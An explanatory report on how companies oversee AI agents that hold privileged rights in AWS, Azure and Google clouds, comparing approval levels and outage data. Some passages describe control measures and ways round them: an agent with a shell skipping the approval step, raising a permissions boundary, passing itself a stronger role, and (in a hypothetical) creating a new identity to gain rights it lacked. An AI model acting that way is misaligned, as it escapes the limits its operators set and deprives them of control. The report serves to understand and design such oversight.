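# Human oversight of AI agents with privileged access to cloud infrastructure

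## What does it mean to give an AI agent privileged access to a cloud?

A cloud is computing that companies rent instead of owning. The servers, disks and networks are in data centres owned by a provider, most often Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft or Google, and the customer's engineers manage them remotely by sending commands. The engineers start servers, change network settings, restore databases and investigate failures, including at night.

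Some companies now hand part of this work to AI agents. An AI agent here is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, mainly commands that inspect and change cloud systems. It can read the logs of a failing application, guess at the cause, test the guess with further commands and, if its owner has given it the rights, make the repair. How much people should be involved in the repair depends on how a cloud grants permissions to any user, human or software.

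### The control plane

Engineers and agents send their commands to the control plane, the interface through which they create, change and delete cloud resources. The term comes from network routers, according to AWS's *Control planes and data planes*. A router's data plane moves packets according to rules that its control plane creates and distributes. In a cloud, running a server and reading or writing its disk belong to the data plane. Launching the server, creating a storage bucket and even requesting a description of a message queue are control-plane actions. After a single launch command, the control plane finds a physical machine with room, allocates a network interface, prepares a disk, generates credentials and adds firewall rules.

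Providers separate the two planes for resilience. Servers that are already running keep running if the control plane fails, as the American bank Capital One notes in *Advice for building resilient systems in AWS*. But the separation doesn't protect servers from mistaken commands, because a working control plane carries out mistaken commands as well as correct ones. A single bad change to a network setting can cut off working servers.

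### Roles, credentials and kinds of right

A permission is the right to perform one kind of action on one kind of resource. Google Cloud writes each one as a service, a resource and a verb. For example, `compute.instances.list` lets the holder see which servers exist, and `compute.instances.stop` lets the holder stop one. A role is a bundle of permissions. Credentials are the keys or tokens a caller uses to prove its identity to the control plane.

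An AWS role does not belong to a particular person. AWS's *IAM roles* explains that each role has a trust policy, which names who can assume it, and a permissions policy, which lists what the role can do. A person or program that assumes a role receives temporary credentials, valid for at most twelve hours, and gives up their own permissions while using the role.

AWS's *Access levels in policy summaries* groups creating, modifying and deleting resources under "Write", and Google's Writer role likewise lets its holder create and delete resources in most services. A company that wants its agent to edit but never delete therefore has to build that restriction itself. AWS also leaves firewall rules out of its "Permissions management" category, so an agent that cannot change anyone's permissions may still be able to open a database to the internet.

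The right to grant permissions needs the most care, because its holder can use it to gain every other permission. In Microsoft's *Azure built-in roles for Privileged*, a Contributor can manage every resource but cannot assign roles, while an Owner can do both. A User Access Administrator can read everything and manage access but cannot change resources directly, although it can assign itself a role that allows this.

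Dern (2025), in *AI Agents*, gives a hypothetical example of how an agent might gradually gain privileged access. A company lets an agent read billing data to suggest savings. The suggestions are good, so developers let it switch off idle servers too, and by mistake they also give it the right to modify access policies. When the agent lacks the rights to act on a server, it creates a new identity that has them, finishes the job and leaves the identity in place. The example comes from a company that sells identity security, but each step uses only rights that the developers had granted.

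Privileged access covers both dangers: it means rights to change or delete live systems, or to change who has such rights.

### Whose agent, and whose credentials

An agent can come by privileged access in three quite different ways, and they differ in who is able to limit it.

A company that builds its own agent and runs it in its own account writes the agent's role and controls its code. In guidance from April 2026, AWS recommends using the code to give the agent a narrower set of rights for each tool it calls, so that a tool for reading files never has the right to delete them.

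Alternatively, the cloud provider supplies the agent, and the customer grants it access through a role in the customer's account whose trust policy names the provider's service. For example, when a customer switches on AWS's operations agent from the support console, AWS creates such a role with permissions to investigate. The customer decides what the role allows, but the provider decides how the agent behaves within those limits and can change that behaviour with an update.

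When an engineer installs a coding agent on a laptop, the agent picks up whatever cloud credentials the laptop already holds. AWS observes that these are often administrator credentials, or even the role that runs the live system. Whoever approved those rights expected them to be used by a person who would recognise the customer database and leave it alone. The agent has the same rights without that judgment. The company cannot easily change the agent's code, so it has to set limits before the agent starts, for example by capping what any role on that laptop can do. The agent's commands also look the same as the engineer's in the cloud, unless someone has arranged for them to carry a label.

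### What an agent can reach, and whether it must ask

"The agent has access to production" and "the agent acts on its own" sound like much the same statement. They answer separate questions. Permission determines which systems the agent can reach. Approval determines whether it must ask a person before it acts. Microsoft, in the documentation for its own operations agent, treats the two as separate settings and lets the agent act only when both conditions hold. Any combination is possible:

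| | Always asks before a change | Never asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide rights** | An operations agent whose role covers almost every service, but whose every change waits for an engineer's click | A coding agent with an engineer's administrator credentials and its prompts switched off |
| **Narrow rights** | An agent that can only add routes in one network, and asks each time | An agent that can only restart one test application, and does so unprompted |

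Both combinations in the top row of the table exist in practice. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) is a ready-made set of permissions for AWS's operations agent to make changes that an operator has approved. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026), an engineer's test of the agent, reproduces the policy's text. The policy allows every action on every resource, except most actions in nine services that deal with accounts, identities and credentials. AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* describes the opposite case, a one-line setting in coding agents that removes the approval prompt from every tool call, and warns engineers against using it.

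If an agent has broad permissions but a person must approve its actions, safety depends on the person who reads the approval prompt and on the agent being unable to bypass it. The agent could bypass it without anyone noticing. AWS points out that an agent with a command shell can call the cloud directly instead of going through the intermediary software its owner meant it to use. If an agent has narrow permissions and needs no approval, safety depends on whoever set those permissions. This works without a person on duty, but it also means no one is there to notice if the permissions are wrong.

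It also matters what approval allows an agent to do. When Microsoft's agent lacks a right, it asks the user for temporary access and then acts on that person's behalf, even in the mode where it otherwise acts without asking, so approval can extend its access. In AWS's design, as of August 2026, approval can only permit something that the role already allows. Once the operator approves, the agent receives temporary credentials with a session policy, a temporary rule that limits the role's rights for that session to the single approved operation. Takayama reports that the agent refuses to delete resources even where the role permits it and the operator has approved.

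### Five levels of oversight

Engineers studied how to divide work between people and computers long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and set out ten levels from full human control to full computer control. In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the version that most later work cites, which Gawron (2019) reproduces in *Automation in Aviation*. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto. At level 7 it acts and then always informs the human. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

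The 2000 paper added that automation can apply separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For example, a cloud agent may do all the gathering and analysis by itself, running hundreds of queries that no one checks, and still have no power to change anything.

Five levels are enough to describe how companies oversee agents that work on cloud systems:

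| Oversight level | What the agent does | What people do | Nearest step of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Investigates and advises | Make every change | 2 to 4 |
| Per-action approval | Proposes each change and runs it after a yes | Agree to or refuse each change | 5 |
| Plan approval | Runs a sequence of changes, or one stage of it, after a yes | Approve the sequence or the stage | 5, for a batch |
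| Bounded autonomy | Acts without asking, inside limits | Set the limits beforehand and receive notice | 7 |
| Unattended autonomy | Acts with all the rights it holds | Do not review its actions as they happen | 8 to 10 |

Automation can increase with little loss of human control, although a single ladder like this suggests that every gain in one reduces the other. A team that lets an agent restart one test application without asking gives up very little control, because the team still sets the agent's permissions. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, was also impatient with the old argument over whether operators should stay "in the loop" at all, and wrote that the real debate is about which level to use.

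### One missing route at each level

An application's servers might sit in a private network and reach the outside world through a gateway. A route table, which is a short list that pairs destination addresses with the next device on the way, directs their traffic to the gateway. If someone deletes the line that points to the gateway, the servers and gateway keep running, but the application can no longer reach the outside service it depends on, and customers see errors until someone restores the line with a single command.

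At the read-only level, the agent detects the alarm, reads the route table, finds the gap and reports it, perhaps with the exact command to run. An engineer checks the finding and runs the command under their own credentials. AWS recommends this arrangement for investigations, advising customers not to give the roles its agent uses permission to modify or delete anything. A separate role has permission to make changes, and customers can leave it unconfigured.

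In August 2026, Takayama tested per-action approval on almost exactly this fault, staged in a demonstration application. The agent investigated, wrote a repair plan and asked to run the command `CreateRoute`. Takayama pressed "Approve", the route appeared in the table, and the application recovered. In an earlier attempt, the fault was a deleted firewall rule in front of a database. The agent diagnosed it and planned the repair but could not run it, because AWS had left that command off its list of supported actions. The agent was therefore limited to read-only for that repair, which shows that the level of oversight can vary by the kind of action an agent takes.

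Under plan approval, the engineer would see the whole sequence at once: save a copy of the route table, add the route, test the connection, and remove the route if the test fails. The engineer approves the plan once, and the agent carries out the steps without asking again.

Under bounded autonomy, the team sets limits in advance on what the agent may do alone. It might let the agent restore a route in this one network, at most once an hour, if the route existed within the past day. The agent can then repair the fault overnight and post a message for the team to read in the morning. If the missing route belongs to a network that other applications share, the limits do not cover it and the agent has to wake someone.

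An agent with unattended autonomy restores the route by any means its rights allow, with no one watching. Depending on its diagnosis, it might add the missing line, rebuild the gateway, or loosen the firewall.

Suppose a security engineer had removed the route on purpose, to isolate a server that an intruder had broken into. The route table looks the same in both cases. At the first three levels, a person who knows about the intruder can say no, if the question reaches them and they read it. Under bounded autonomy, the outcome depends on whether the team foresaw such a case when it set the limits. An unattended agent may well reconnect the intruder and record the incident as solved.

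### Fast repairs and fast mistakes

Four measures help judge how much such a mistake matters. Blast radius is the set of systems and customers that one mistaken action can harm. The route above could harm a single application, while a mistake in a shared network could harm a whole company. Reversibility is how completely and quickly someone can undo the action. One command removes a wrongly added route, but it does not undo what the intruder did in the meantime. A deleted database cannot be recovered without a backup. Change failure rate is the share of changes to a live system that cause a fault needing repair. Mean time to recovery (MTTR) is the average time from the start of a fault until service is restored.

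The case for letting agents act rests mostly on faster recovery, since an agent can start work immediately at any hour. A director at the audiobook company Audible, quoted on AWS's product page, reports that its agent finds causes in minutes and saves up to 20 hours per incident, with the biggest gains overnight. This is a customer testimonial in an advertisement, and it concerns diagnosis, which a read-only agent can do just as well. Speed also makes mistakes more dangerous. AWS warns that an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds, so a wrong command, or a thousand commands based on a wrong idea, takes effect before anyone has read the log. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether agents should go beyond diagnosis and make changes. During the working day, approving a route takes a few seconds. At night, someone must wake an engineer, who then has to work out what has happened,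 and Sheridan cautions that people sometimes need much longer for this than system designers expect. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how often the agent is wrong and how often the engineer would notice.

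## What may the cloud providers' agents do today?

When a company uses its cloud provider's own agent, the provider decides which of the five levels of oversight are available and which one a new customer starts at. As of December 2026, AWS's agent changes nothing in a customer's account until a person approves the change. Microsoft's documentation from earlier in the year describes an agent that can make changes by itself once a customer allows it to.

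### AWS until August 2026: investigation only

AWS released its operations agent for general use on 30 March 2026, according to AWS's *Document history*. The company called it DevOps Agent until about the start of December, then renamed it AWS Ops Agent. For almost five months the agent could investigate faults in a customer's account but not repair them. Takayama, who had followed the updates to its permissions, noted that all of them had extended what it could read. Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026) gives the examples of read-only access to cost reports and private network connections, which AWS had recently added.

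AWS also restricted what its agent can read. In May it documented a guardrail that divides permissions into those the agent has by default, those a customer may add and those that stay blocked. In August it expanded the permissions a customer may add to include everything in its general read-only policy, plus `kms:Decrypt`, which lets the agent decrypt data. An agent with that permission still cannot break a running system, but it may see customer records that most engineers never open.

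During an investigation, the agent can also write and run its own code in a sandbox, an isolated computer where a program cannot harm anything outside it. AWS introduced the sandbox as a preview in July. AWS routes the sandbox's calls to the cloud through an intermediary that passes only read operations, so the agent's scripts cannot change or delete resources. The agent therefore cannot use the sandbox to skip the approval step, as an agent with an ordinary command shell could.

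### How an approved change runs on AWS

On 25 August 2026 AWS added "directed actions", which its *What's new* defines as operations that a user explicitly asks the agent to perform. Read-only actions are on by default. Actions that create or modify resources are off until a customer takes two steps to turn them on.

The customer first registers an action role in each account where the agent may make changes. The role can use AWS's ready-made policy, which covers nearly every service outside identity and account management, or a narrower policy that the customer writes. AWS calls the role a ceiling on what the agent can do in that account, and the agent never holds all of those permissions at once. The customer then enables agent actions in the settings. This setting has no effect in accounts without an action role, so a company can allow repairs in a test account and keep its live accounts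 read-only. In October AWS published a template for the role, because roles without the right trust settings had been failing when the agent requested credentials.

In the earlier example of the missing route, when an engineer asks the agent to carry out its mitigation plan, the agent prepares the `CreateRoute` command and then pauses.

AWS's *ApprovalAction* describes how an agent pauses for an engineer's approval. The service sends the engineer a request with an identifier for the suspended step. The reply includes that identifier and a decision, either approved or rejected, and the service resumes the agent accordingly. Because the software that runs the agent enforces the wait, this is more dependable than instructing a language model to ask first.

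After an engineer approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials for the action role. A session policy limits these credentials to the approved operation and the resources it affects. The control plane accepts a command only when both the role and the session policy allow it. If the agent tried to alter a database with credentials issued for a different operation, the control plane would reject the command, even though the role permits database changes. CloudTrail, AWS's log of commands to the control plane, links both the approval and the action to the engineer who approved it.

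A fault can remain unrepaired even when the customer and the engineer have both approved the repair, because the agent may build session policies only from a list of supported actions that AWS maintains. This limit stopped the firewall repair in Takayama's test. The ready-made policy allowed the command, but AWS had left it off the list.

The agent also refuses three kinds of operation after approval, whatever the role allows:

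| Operation, as of August 2026 | AWS's ready-made policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Add a route | Allows it | Runs after approval |
| Add a firewall rule for a database | Allows it | Blocked: not on AWS's list |
| Delete a server, storage bucket, table, function or stack | Allows it | Refused even after approval |
| Change a permissions boundary | Excludes it | Refused even after approval |
| Start a server or function with a role attached | Excludes passing the role | Refused even after approval |

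A permissions boundary caps what a role can do, whatever the role's own policy grants. An agent that could raise the cap could escape a control meant to restrain it. Permission to pass a role is a less obvious danger. An engineer who starts a server can attach a role to it, and programs on the server then act with that role's rights. An agent with the same permission could start a server with a role more powerful than its own and work through it.

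For customers on the ready-made policy, the agent's refusals about boundaries and roles are a second safeguard, because the policy already excludes both. But the policy allows deletion, and AWS relies on the agent's refusal to ensure that humans do it. AWS wants operators to delete resources with their own credentials, and the agent can explain how. The agent can still take an application offline without deleting anything, for example by setting a wrong route or reducing a capacity limit.

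AWS controls some of these limits. It maintains the list of supported actions and the ready-made policy, which it created in June and edited in August, six days before the launch. When AWS edits such a policy, the new version normally applies to every role that uses it. A company that uses the ready-made policy has therefore consented in advance to most of what AWS may later add to the list. A company that wants a fixed limit has to write its own policy, and any action outside that policy then fails when the agent tries to run it, even if the action was approved.

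### From single actions to staged plans

Since August AWS has extended the agent's reach in two ways. On 19 November it documented how to connect, in one step, all or part of a company's AWS organisation, the structure that groups its accounts. AWS quotes an engineer at United Airlines who says the airline has more than 500 accounts. On 20 November AWS expanded directed actions in GitHub, GitLab and Azure DevOps (code platforms), ServiceNow (ticketing) and PagerDuty (paging). The action role does not apply in these outside services, where the permissions of each connection determine what the agent can do. A company with a careful AWS policy therefore still has to examine its GitHub connection separately.

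The larger change to oversight came on 2 December, when AWS documented mitigation plans that the agent runs one stage at a time. The day before, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reported on a separate launch, AWS Greenlight. An engineer works through a plan in the agent's chat and can stop it partway or roll back changes already made. If a plan includes manual steps, the engineer completes them before the agent continues. Deletions could be among these steps, since the agent refuses to perform them.

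For each action, AWS promises to show the exact operation, its target and the steps to reverse it, and says that "nothing runs until you approve". The agent also checks beforehand that the action is safe to apply and afterwards that the fault is gone. In this report's terms, AWS has moved from per-action approval towards plan approval. The size of that change depends on how many commands each stage contains. Approving a one-command stage is still per-action approval, but an engineer approving a six-command stage must judge the commands together, including how the fifth will behave after the first four have changed the system.

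Customers can also have their custom agents start without a person present. Since September, an alert from another system has been able to trigger one. An agent triggered overnight may have a diagnosis within minutes, but any directed action that changes an AWS account must still wait for a person to approve it.

### Microsoft: two settings and an approver

Microsoft's counterpart is Azure SRE Agent, named for site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large services running. It became generally available on 10 March 2026. Jain (2026) put Microsoft's own use at more than 1,300 agents and 35,000 mitigated incidents in *Announcing general availability for the Azure SRE Agent*. The incident total does not show how many of the mitigations a person approved.

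Customers set what Azure SRE Agent can access and whether it must ask for approval. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, as of June 2026, describes two access levels. Both apply to resource groups, which Azure customers use to organize servers, databases and networks. A Reader agent can inspect the resources in its groups. A Privileged agent can also change them, because it receives contributor roles for the types of resource in those groups. An agent with no resource groups starts with no permissions.

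An agent with Reader access can do slightly more than read. Every agent receives the Monitoring Contributor role, which Microsoft recommends assigning across the whole subscription, the billing and administrative unit that contains the resource groups. This role lets the agent close alerts and change monitoring settings. Neither action changes a running application, but if the agent closes an alert by mistake, an engineer may not look into the problem.

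The second setting is the run mode. In Review mode the agent proposes an action and waits. Microsoft's example is a live web application that has slowed down for lack of memory: the agent proposes a restart, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and shows buttons to approve or deny. In Autonomous mode it restarts the application and reports afterwards. As of March 2026, the two settings combine like this when the agent wants to make a change:

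| | Review mode | Autonomous mode |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent holds the permission** | Asks for consent, then acts with its own rights | Acts at once and reports |
| **Agent lacks the permission** | Asks for consent, then asks to borrow a person's rights | Asks to borrow a person's rights |

A Reader agent in Autonomous mode will therefore usually stop and ask before making a repair. Only an agent that already has permission to make the change can finish the repair without a person.

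Microsoft's agent has a separate mode for each type of incident and each scheduled task, under a global setting that caps them all. The global setting and incident responses default to Review, but scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. This makes no difference while the cap stays at Review. If a team raises the cap so that the agent can restart one test application without approval, any scheduled task created after that can also act without approval unless its author changes the default. An earlier Microsoft post said that by default the agent never changes Azure resources without explicit human approval. That is a fair description of a new agent, but it stops being accurate once someone raises the cap.

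### Who may approve, and whose rights the agent borrows

As of May 2026, a Standard User of Microsoft's SRE Agent can chat with it, run diagnostics and request a repair, but only an SRE Agent Administrator can approve the repair. In Microsoft's example, an engineer asks the agent to fix a configuration fault, the agent drafts a plan, a manager approves it and the agent carries it out. Microsoft enforces this rule on its servers, which reject a Standard User's click even if a button looks active.

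These roles allow separation of duties but don't require it. An administrator can do everything a Standard User can, so one person can request a repair and then approve it. Whoever creates the agent automatically becomes an administrator. On a small team, the same engineer may well set up the agent, ask it for help at night and approve its answer.

An administrator is also the only person who can lend the agent rights it lacks. If a user asks a Reader agent to give an application more capacity and an administrator agrees, the agent performs the operation with the administrator's rights and then returns to its own. The rule covers scheduled and autonomous runs as well as chat. Microsoft accepts only work or school accounts for this.

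When Microsoft's agent borrows an administrator's rights, what it can do depends on who approves the request. An administrator who manages one application can lend the agent rights only to that application, while one who owns the whole subscription can lend far more. On AWS, the approving engineer's seniority does not affect what the agent can do. Microsoft's arrangement has the advantage of letting a company keep its agent's permanent rights very small, but it relies more on the judgment of the most powerful approvers.

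Microsoft's agent can also take a wider range of actions. Microsoft says that customers can automate any operation available through Azure's command-line tool, using custom runbooks (written repair procedures) and subagents. Its guides to run modes, permissions and user roles don't include a list of refused operations like the one AWS provides. They describe no fixed rule that would stop an agent in Autonomous mode from deleting a database if it has permission to do so. Customers can also connect the agent to AWS and Google Cloud, so it may hold rights in a competitor's cloud.

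### Google's engineers and customers

Google's reliability engineers work with AI Operator and Actus to keep the company's own services running. For customers, Google offers an assistant called Gemini Cloud Assist. In a Google walkthrough of a simulated outage, engineers use Gemini, the company's language model, to respond to the fault, and a person approves the changes. This resembles AWS's approved actions and Microsoft's Review mode. The walkthrough shows how approval should work, but a simulation cannot show how closely a tired engineer would read an approval request during a real failure.

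### AWS and Microsoft compared

The starting points of the AWS and Microsoft agents are close together, and their outer limits are far apart:

| | Default oversight level | Widest available level | Actions never allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AWS Ops Agent** (August to December 2026) | Read-only | Plan approval, one stage at a time | Deleting resources, changing permissions boundaries, passing roles, and anything off AWS's list |
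| **Azure SRE Agent** (March to June 2026) | Per-action approval for incidents | Bounded autonomy, or unattended autonomy if the customer grants wide rights and nobody follows the reports | No fixed list; the limits are the agent's own roles and the rights an administrator lends it |

AWS's limits protect a customer who configures the agent carelessly. They also stop a careful customer from letting the agent restore a firewall rule or restart a test server at night without waking anyone, which the customer might have good reason to do. Microsoft lets the customer decide whether to allow such actions, and the customer bears the consequences of a bad decision. Under either design, the value of approval depends on how carefully engineers review requests. An engineer who approves every request gives an AWS customer little more protection than Autonomous mode would, apart from the operations that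 AWS rules out altogether.

### What customers use the agents for

As of December 2026, AWS's product page quotes customers United Airlines, T-Mobile, Capital One, Western Governors University and the restaurant software company Zenchef. All describe an agent that finds causes or coordinates an investigation, and none mentions letting it make a change. Several of the statements use the product's old name and may predate directed actions, so they are weak evidence of what those companies do now.

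AWS Ops Agent cannot make changes in a company's AWS accounts without approval. A company that wants an agent to do so needs a product with an autonomous mode, such as Microsoft's, or an agent that it has built or installed itself. With those agents, the company decides when a person must approve an action, and a provider's list of forbidden operations may not apply.

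## How often do people and conventional automation break cloud systems?

Engineers already break the live systems they maintain, and so does conventional automation, meaning scripts and scheduled programs that follow fixed instructions and contain no language model. Whether an agent that causes one outage a year is a good replacement for them depends on how much work it does and how often the same work failed before.

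### What outage surveys count

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, surveys data centre operators about outages every year. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) reports the answers of 220 people who were asked how far human error had contributed to any significant outage at their organisation in the past three years. Of these, 92% said it was at least a minor contributor, including roughly three in ten who called it a major one.

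The 92% is therefore a share of respondents, not of outages. An operator that had ten outages could be included even if a technician's mistake made only one of them slightly worse. Uptime's analysts restate the figure as nine out of ten outages, but the survey question doesn't support that reading. Their older estimate, which is a share of outages, is that between two-thirds and four-fifths of major ones involve some human error.

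"Some human error" is a broad category. If a generator fails to start because someone maintained it badly, operators usually record a power problem. A misconfigured update may come from a software defect, a wrong change or a failed test, and Uptime treats human error as a contributing factor because these causes cannot be separated reliably. Asked how human error had contributed, 59% of 199 survey respondents chose staff failing to follow procedures.

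Many of these outages also have nothing to do with the control plane. Power was the main cause of 45% of data centres' most recent serious outages, and a cloud customer's engineers and agents don't control a data centre's power supply. Uptime's questions about configuration and change management are more relevant to an agent's work. Failures in this area were named as a common root cause by 41% of respondents with major network outages, nine percentage points fewer than a year earlier, and by 51% of those with major system or software outages. Respondents could pick up to three causes, and the samples were small (122 and 74 people), so these figures give only a rough idea of how common such failures are. They don't measure how often a change goes wrong.

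### Failures per change

Change failure rate does measure how often changes go wrong. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, calculates it from deployments, each of which puts a new version of some software into use. In DORA's latest survey, Google (2025) asked respondents roughly what percentage of their changes degraded the service and then needed a repair, such as a patch or a return to the previous version:

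| Changes that fail, by respondents' own estimate | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 2% or fewer | 8.5% |
| 2% to 4% | 8.1% |
| 4% to 8% | 19.6% |
| 8% to 16% | 26% |
| 16% to 32% | 19.5% |
| 32% to 64% | 12.5% |
| More than 64% | 5.9% |

The median respondent reported a failure rate of 8% to 16% for software releases, and nearly two in five reported a rate above 16%. Respondents estimated these rates from memory, and a "failure" can be anything from a slow page to a complete outage. The survey has no separate figure for restoring a route or restarting a server, but I expect these changes to fail less often because they are usually much smaller than a release.

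Recovery times vary even more. About 21% of respondents generally restore service within an hour of a failed change and another 35% within a day, while about 15% need more than a week. Unlike MTTR, this measure covers only faults caused by a change, so it excludes failures caused by a broken disk or a sudden surge of visitors.

Google also asked what share of a team's deployments were rework, meaning unplanned and made only to fix a bug that users could see. Nearly half the respondents put the share above 16%. Evidently, some faults reach users and take up engineers' time even though no one thinks of them as outages.

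The survey's figures mostly describe a time before agents, since 61% of respondents had never used AI in agent mode, where it makes changes without direct supervision. But they don't isolate people working without AI, because 90% of respondents already used it at work. The figures are also likely to remain the latest for a while. In *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), the technology journalist Jennifer Riggins discusses Google's decision to stop running the annual survey and doubts that anything can replace it.

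### Why a share of outages is not an error rate

Suppose a company has ten outages in a year, and traces seven to changes that people made by hand and three to scripts. People cause 70% of the outages. Whether people are the less reliable of the two depends on how many changes each made, and the 70% is the same in both of these invented companies:

| | Changes | Outages | Outages per 1,000 changes |
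|---|---|---|---|
| **Company A:** people | 7,000 | 7 | 1 |
| **Company A:** scripts | 1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| **Company B:** people | 7,000 | 7 | 1 |
| **Company B:** scripts | 60,000 | 3 | 0.05 |

At Company A, scripts cause three times as many outages per change as people, who make 87.5% of the changes and cause 70% of the outages. People cause fewer outages per change than scripts whenever their share of the changes is larger than their share of the outages. At Company B, people cause twenty times as many outages per change as scripts.

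Uptime's figures lack a denominator, the number of actions taken. Google's survey has one but does not separate changes made by hand from changes made by scripts, so neither survey can show whether people or scripts are safer. Claims about agents need the same denominator. If a company says its agent caused two of last year's forty outages, readers can tell almost nothing about the agent's reliability without knowing how many changes it made.

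The denominator, the number of changes, can also grow quickly. Spotify's monthly merged code changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). In a more extreme case from Coelho's interview, Anthropic went from about 2,500 merged changes a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 in September. If a company's outages doubled while its changes rose twelvefold, each change would be one-sixth as likely to cause an outage, but customers would still experience twice as many outages.

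Even a proper failure rate can mislead if people and automation do different work. Companies tend to script routine changes and leave the harder ones to engineers, so a higher failure rate for people may only reflect the difficulty of their work. A fair comparison requires the same kind of change in the same kind of system.

### Two slips at the keyboard

Operators' own accident reports can show how a single wrong action turns into an outage, which the surveys leave out. They can't show how often this happens, because companies publish such reports mainly about their worst outages.

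On 28 February 2017, AWS engineers were investigating a slow billing system for S3, the company's storage service. An authorised engineer following an established playbook ran a command to remove a few servers, but entered one input incorrectly and removed many more, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. The extra servers supported the index that records where every stored object is and the system that allocates space for new objects. Both systems needed a full restart.

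The tool removed the servers quickly and had no safeguard to stop it from going below a minimum. S3 stopped serving requests in AWS's Northern Virginia region, and other services that relied on it failed too, including the launching of new servers. AWS had not fully restarted these systems in its larger regions for years, and the safety checks took longer than expected. Full service returned after 4 hours and 17 minutes. For the first two hours, AWS could not update its status page properly because the page's console depended on S3.

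Four weeks earlier, on 31 January 2017, GitLab, which hosts software projects, lost part of its database. Its primary database and standby copy were on machines named `db1.cluster.gitlab.com` and `db2.cluster.gitlab.com`. After hours of heavy load, the standby fell so far behind that engineers had to wipe it and copy everything again. The copying tool then showed no useful output. This was normal, according to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), but the written procedures did not mention it and the colleague who knew was away. At about 23:30 an engineer guessed that leftover files were in the way and decided to wipe the standby again, but ran the command on the primary by mistake.

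The engineer noticed within a second or two and stopped the command, but it had already deleted about 300 GB. This became a disaster because there were no regular backups. The backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been stopping with an error. It sent warnings by email, but the mail server rejected them, and nobody was responsible for testing backups. GitLab recovered from a copy that an engineer had happened to make six hours earlier for a test. Because that copy was on slow disks, the site was down for about 18 hours. GitLab permanently lost the changes made after the copy, which it estimated at 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts.

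InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) counts the engineers' tiredness among the causes. This is plausible, since the mistake came late in the evening after a long effort to manage the load, but GitLab's own list of causes emphasises missing documentation and untested backups.

### A working script and the wrong list

In April 2022, Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking tool Jira that many companies use, wanted to remove an outdated add-on from customers' sites. A site holds all of a customer's Atlassian products. One team asked another to run an existing deletion script. According to Atlassian's post-incident review (Atlassian, 2022), the requesting team supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the add-on. The interface that performed the deletions accepted either kind and did not warn which it had received.

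The wrong list passed all of Atlassian's checks. Colleagues who reviewed the script looked at which interface it called but did not check the identifiers. Atlassian tested the script in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, but those identifiers did not exist there and so could not cause trouble. It also tried the script on 30 live sites first, which went without problems because someone had collected those 30 identifiers before the misunderstanding.

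The next run started at 07:38 on 5 April and deleted 883 sites in 23 minutes. A customer complained after eight minutes, but the script finished before anyone connected the complaint to it. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions came through a standard process. TechRadar (2022) quotes Atlassian as saying that the script could either mark data for deletion or delete it permanently, and that engineers had run it in the permanent mode.

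The Atlassian accident affected 775 customers. None lost more than five minutes of data, because the backups worked. Atlassian knew how to restore one site at a time but had never practised restoring hundreds at once. Its first method took about 70 steps, and some customers waited up to 14 days to get their sites back.

The error rate for this script depends on what counts as one action. The script ran twice in the live system and failed once, a rate of 50%. Counted by target, it was wrong 883 times out of 913, or 97%. In a change failure rate like Google's, the whole incident is one failed change and counts the same as a slow web page that someone fixes in ten minutes.

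### An outage with nobody at the keyboard

The AWS outage of October 2025 began without any human command. DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, which translates a name into numerical addresses. These addresses change constantly as AWS adds and replaces equipment, so AWS uses automation to update the DNS records.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components. A Planner regularly writes a new plan of which addresses to use, and three independent Enactors apply the plans. Having three is a safety measure, so that one can fail without harm. Before an Enactor starts to apply a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in use. On the night of 19 October this happened:

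1. One Enactor made its check, found its plan newer, and then suffered unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a faster Enactor applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was out of date by then.
4. The faster Enactor, cleaning up after itself, deleted plans that were far older than its own. One of them was the plan now in use.

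The deletion left DynamoDB's main address in the region empty. It also left the automation in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a new plan, so the automation could not repair the address as it normally would. A second check immediately before each replacement would probably have prevented the accident, as would a rule against deleting a plan in use.

Engineers found the fault after 50 minutes and restored the addresses by hand after 2 hours and 37 minutes. By then, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. It tried to reconnect to them all at once, but there were so many that attempts expired before they could finish, and the retries lengthened the queue. AWS had no procedure for this. Its engineers slowed the incoming work and restarted machines selectively until the queue cleared. Later that morning, another automatic system took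 working capacity out of service because its health checks were giving unreliable results, and engineers switched it off. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, and AWS did not finish repairing some customers' data warehouses until the next morning.

### How people and scripts fail differently

People mistype, confuse two machines whose names differ by one digit, skip steps and get tired, but a person who makes a mistake today may well do the same task correctly tomorrow. People can also stop when something looks wrong, as the GitLab engineer did during the deletion, although no rule required it. This is not a reliable safeguard. The GitLab engineer stopped too late to save the database, and the AWS engineer in 2017 set off the damage with one command. Still, a person deleting 883 customer sites by hand might have wondered why the screen showed whole sites.

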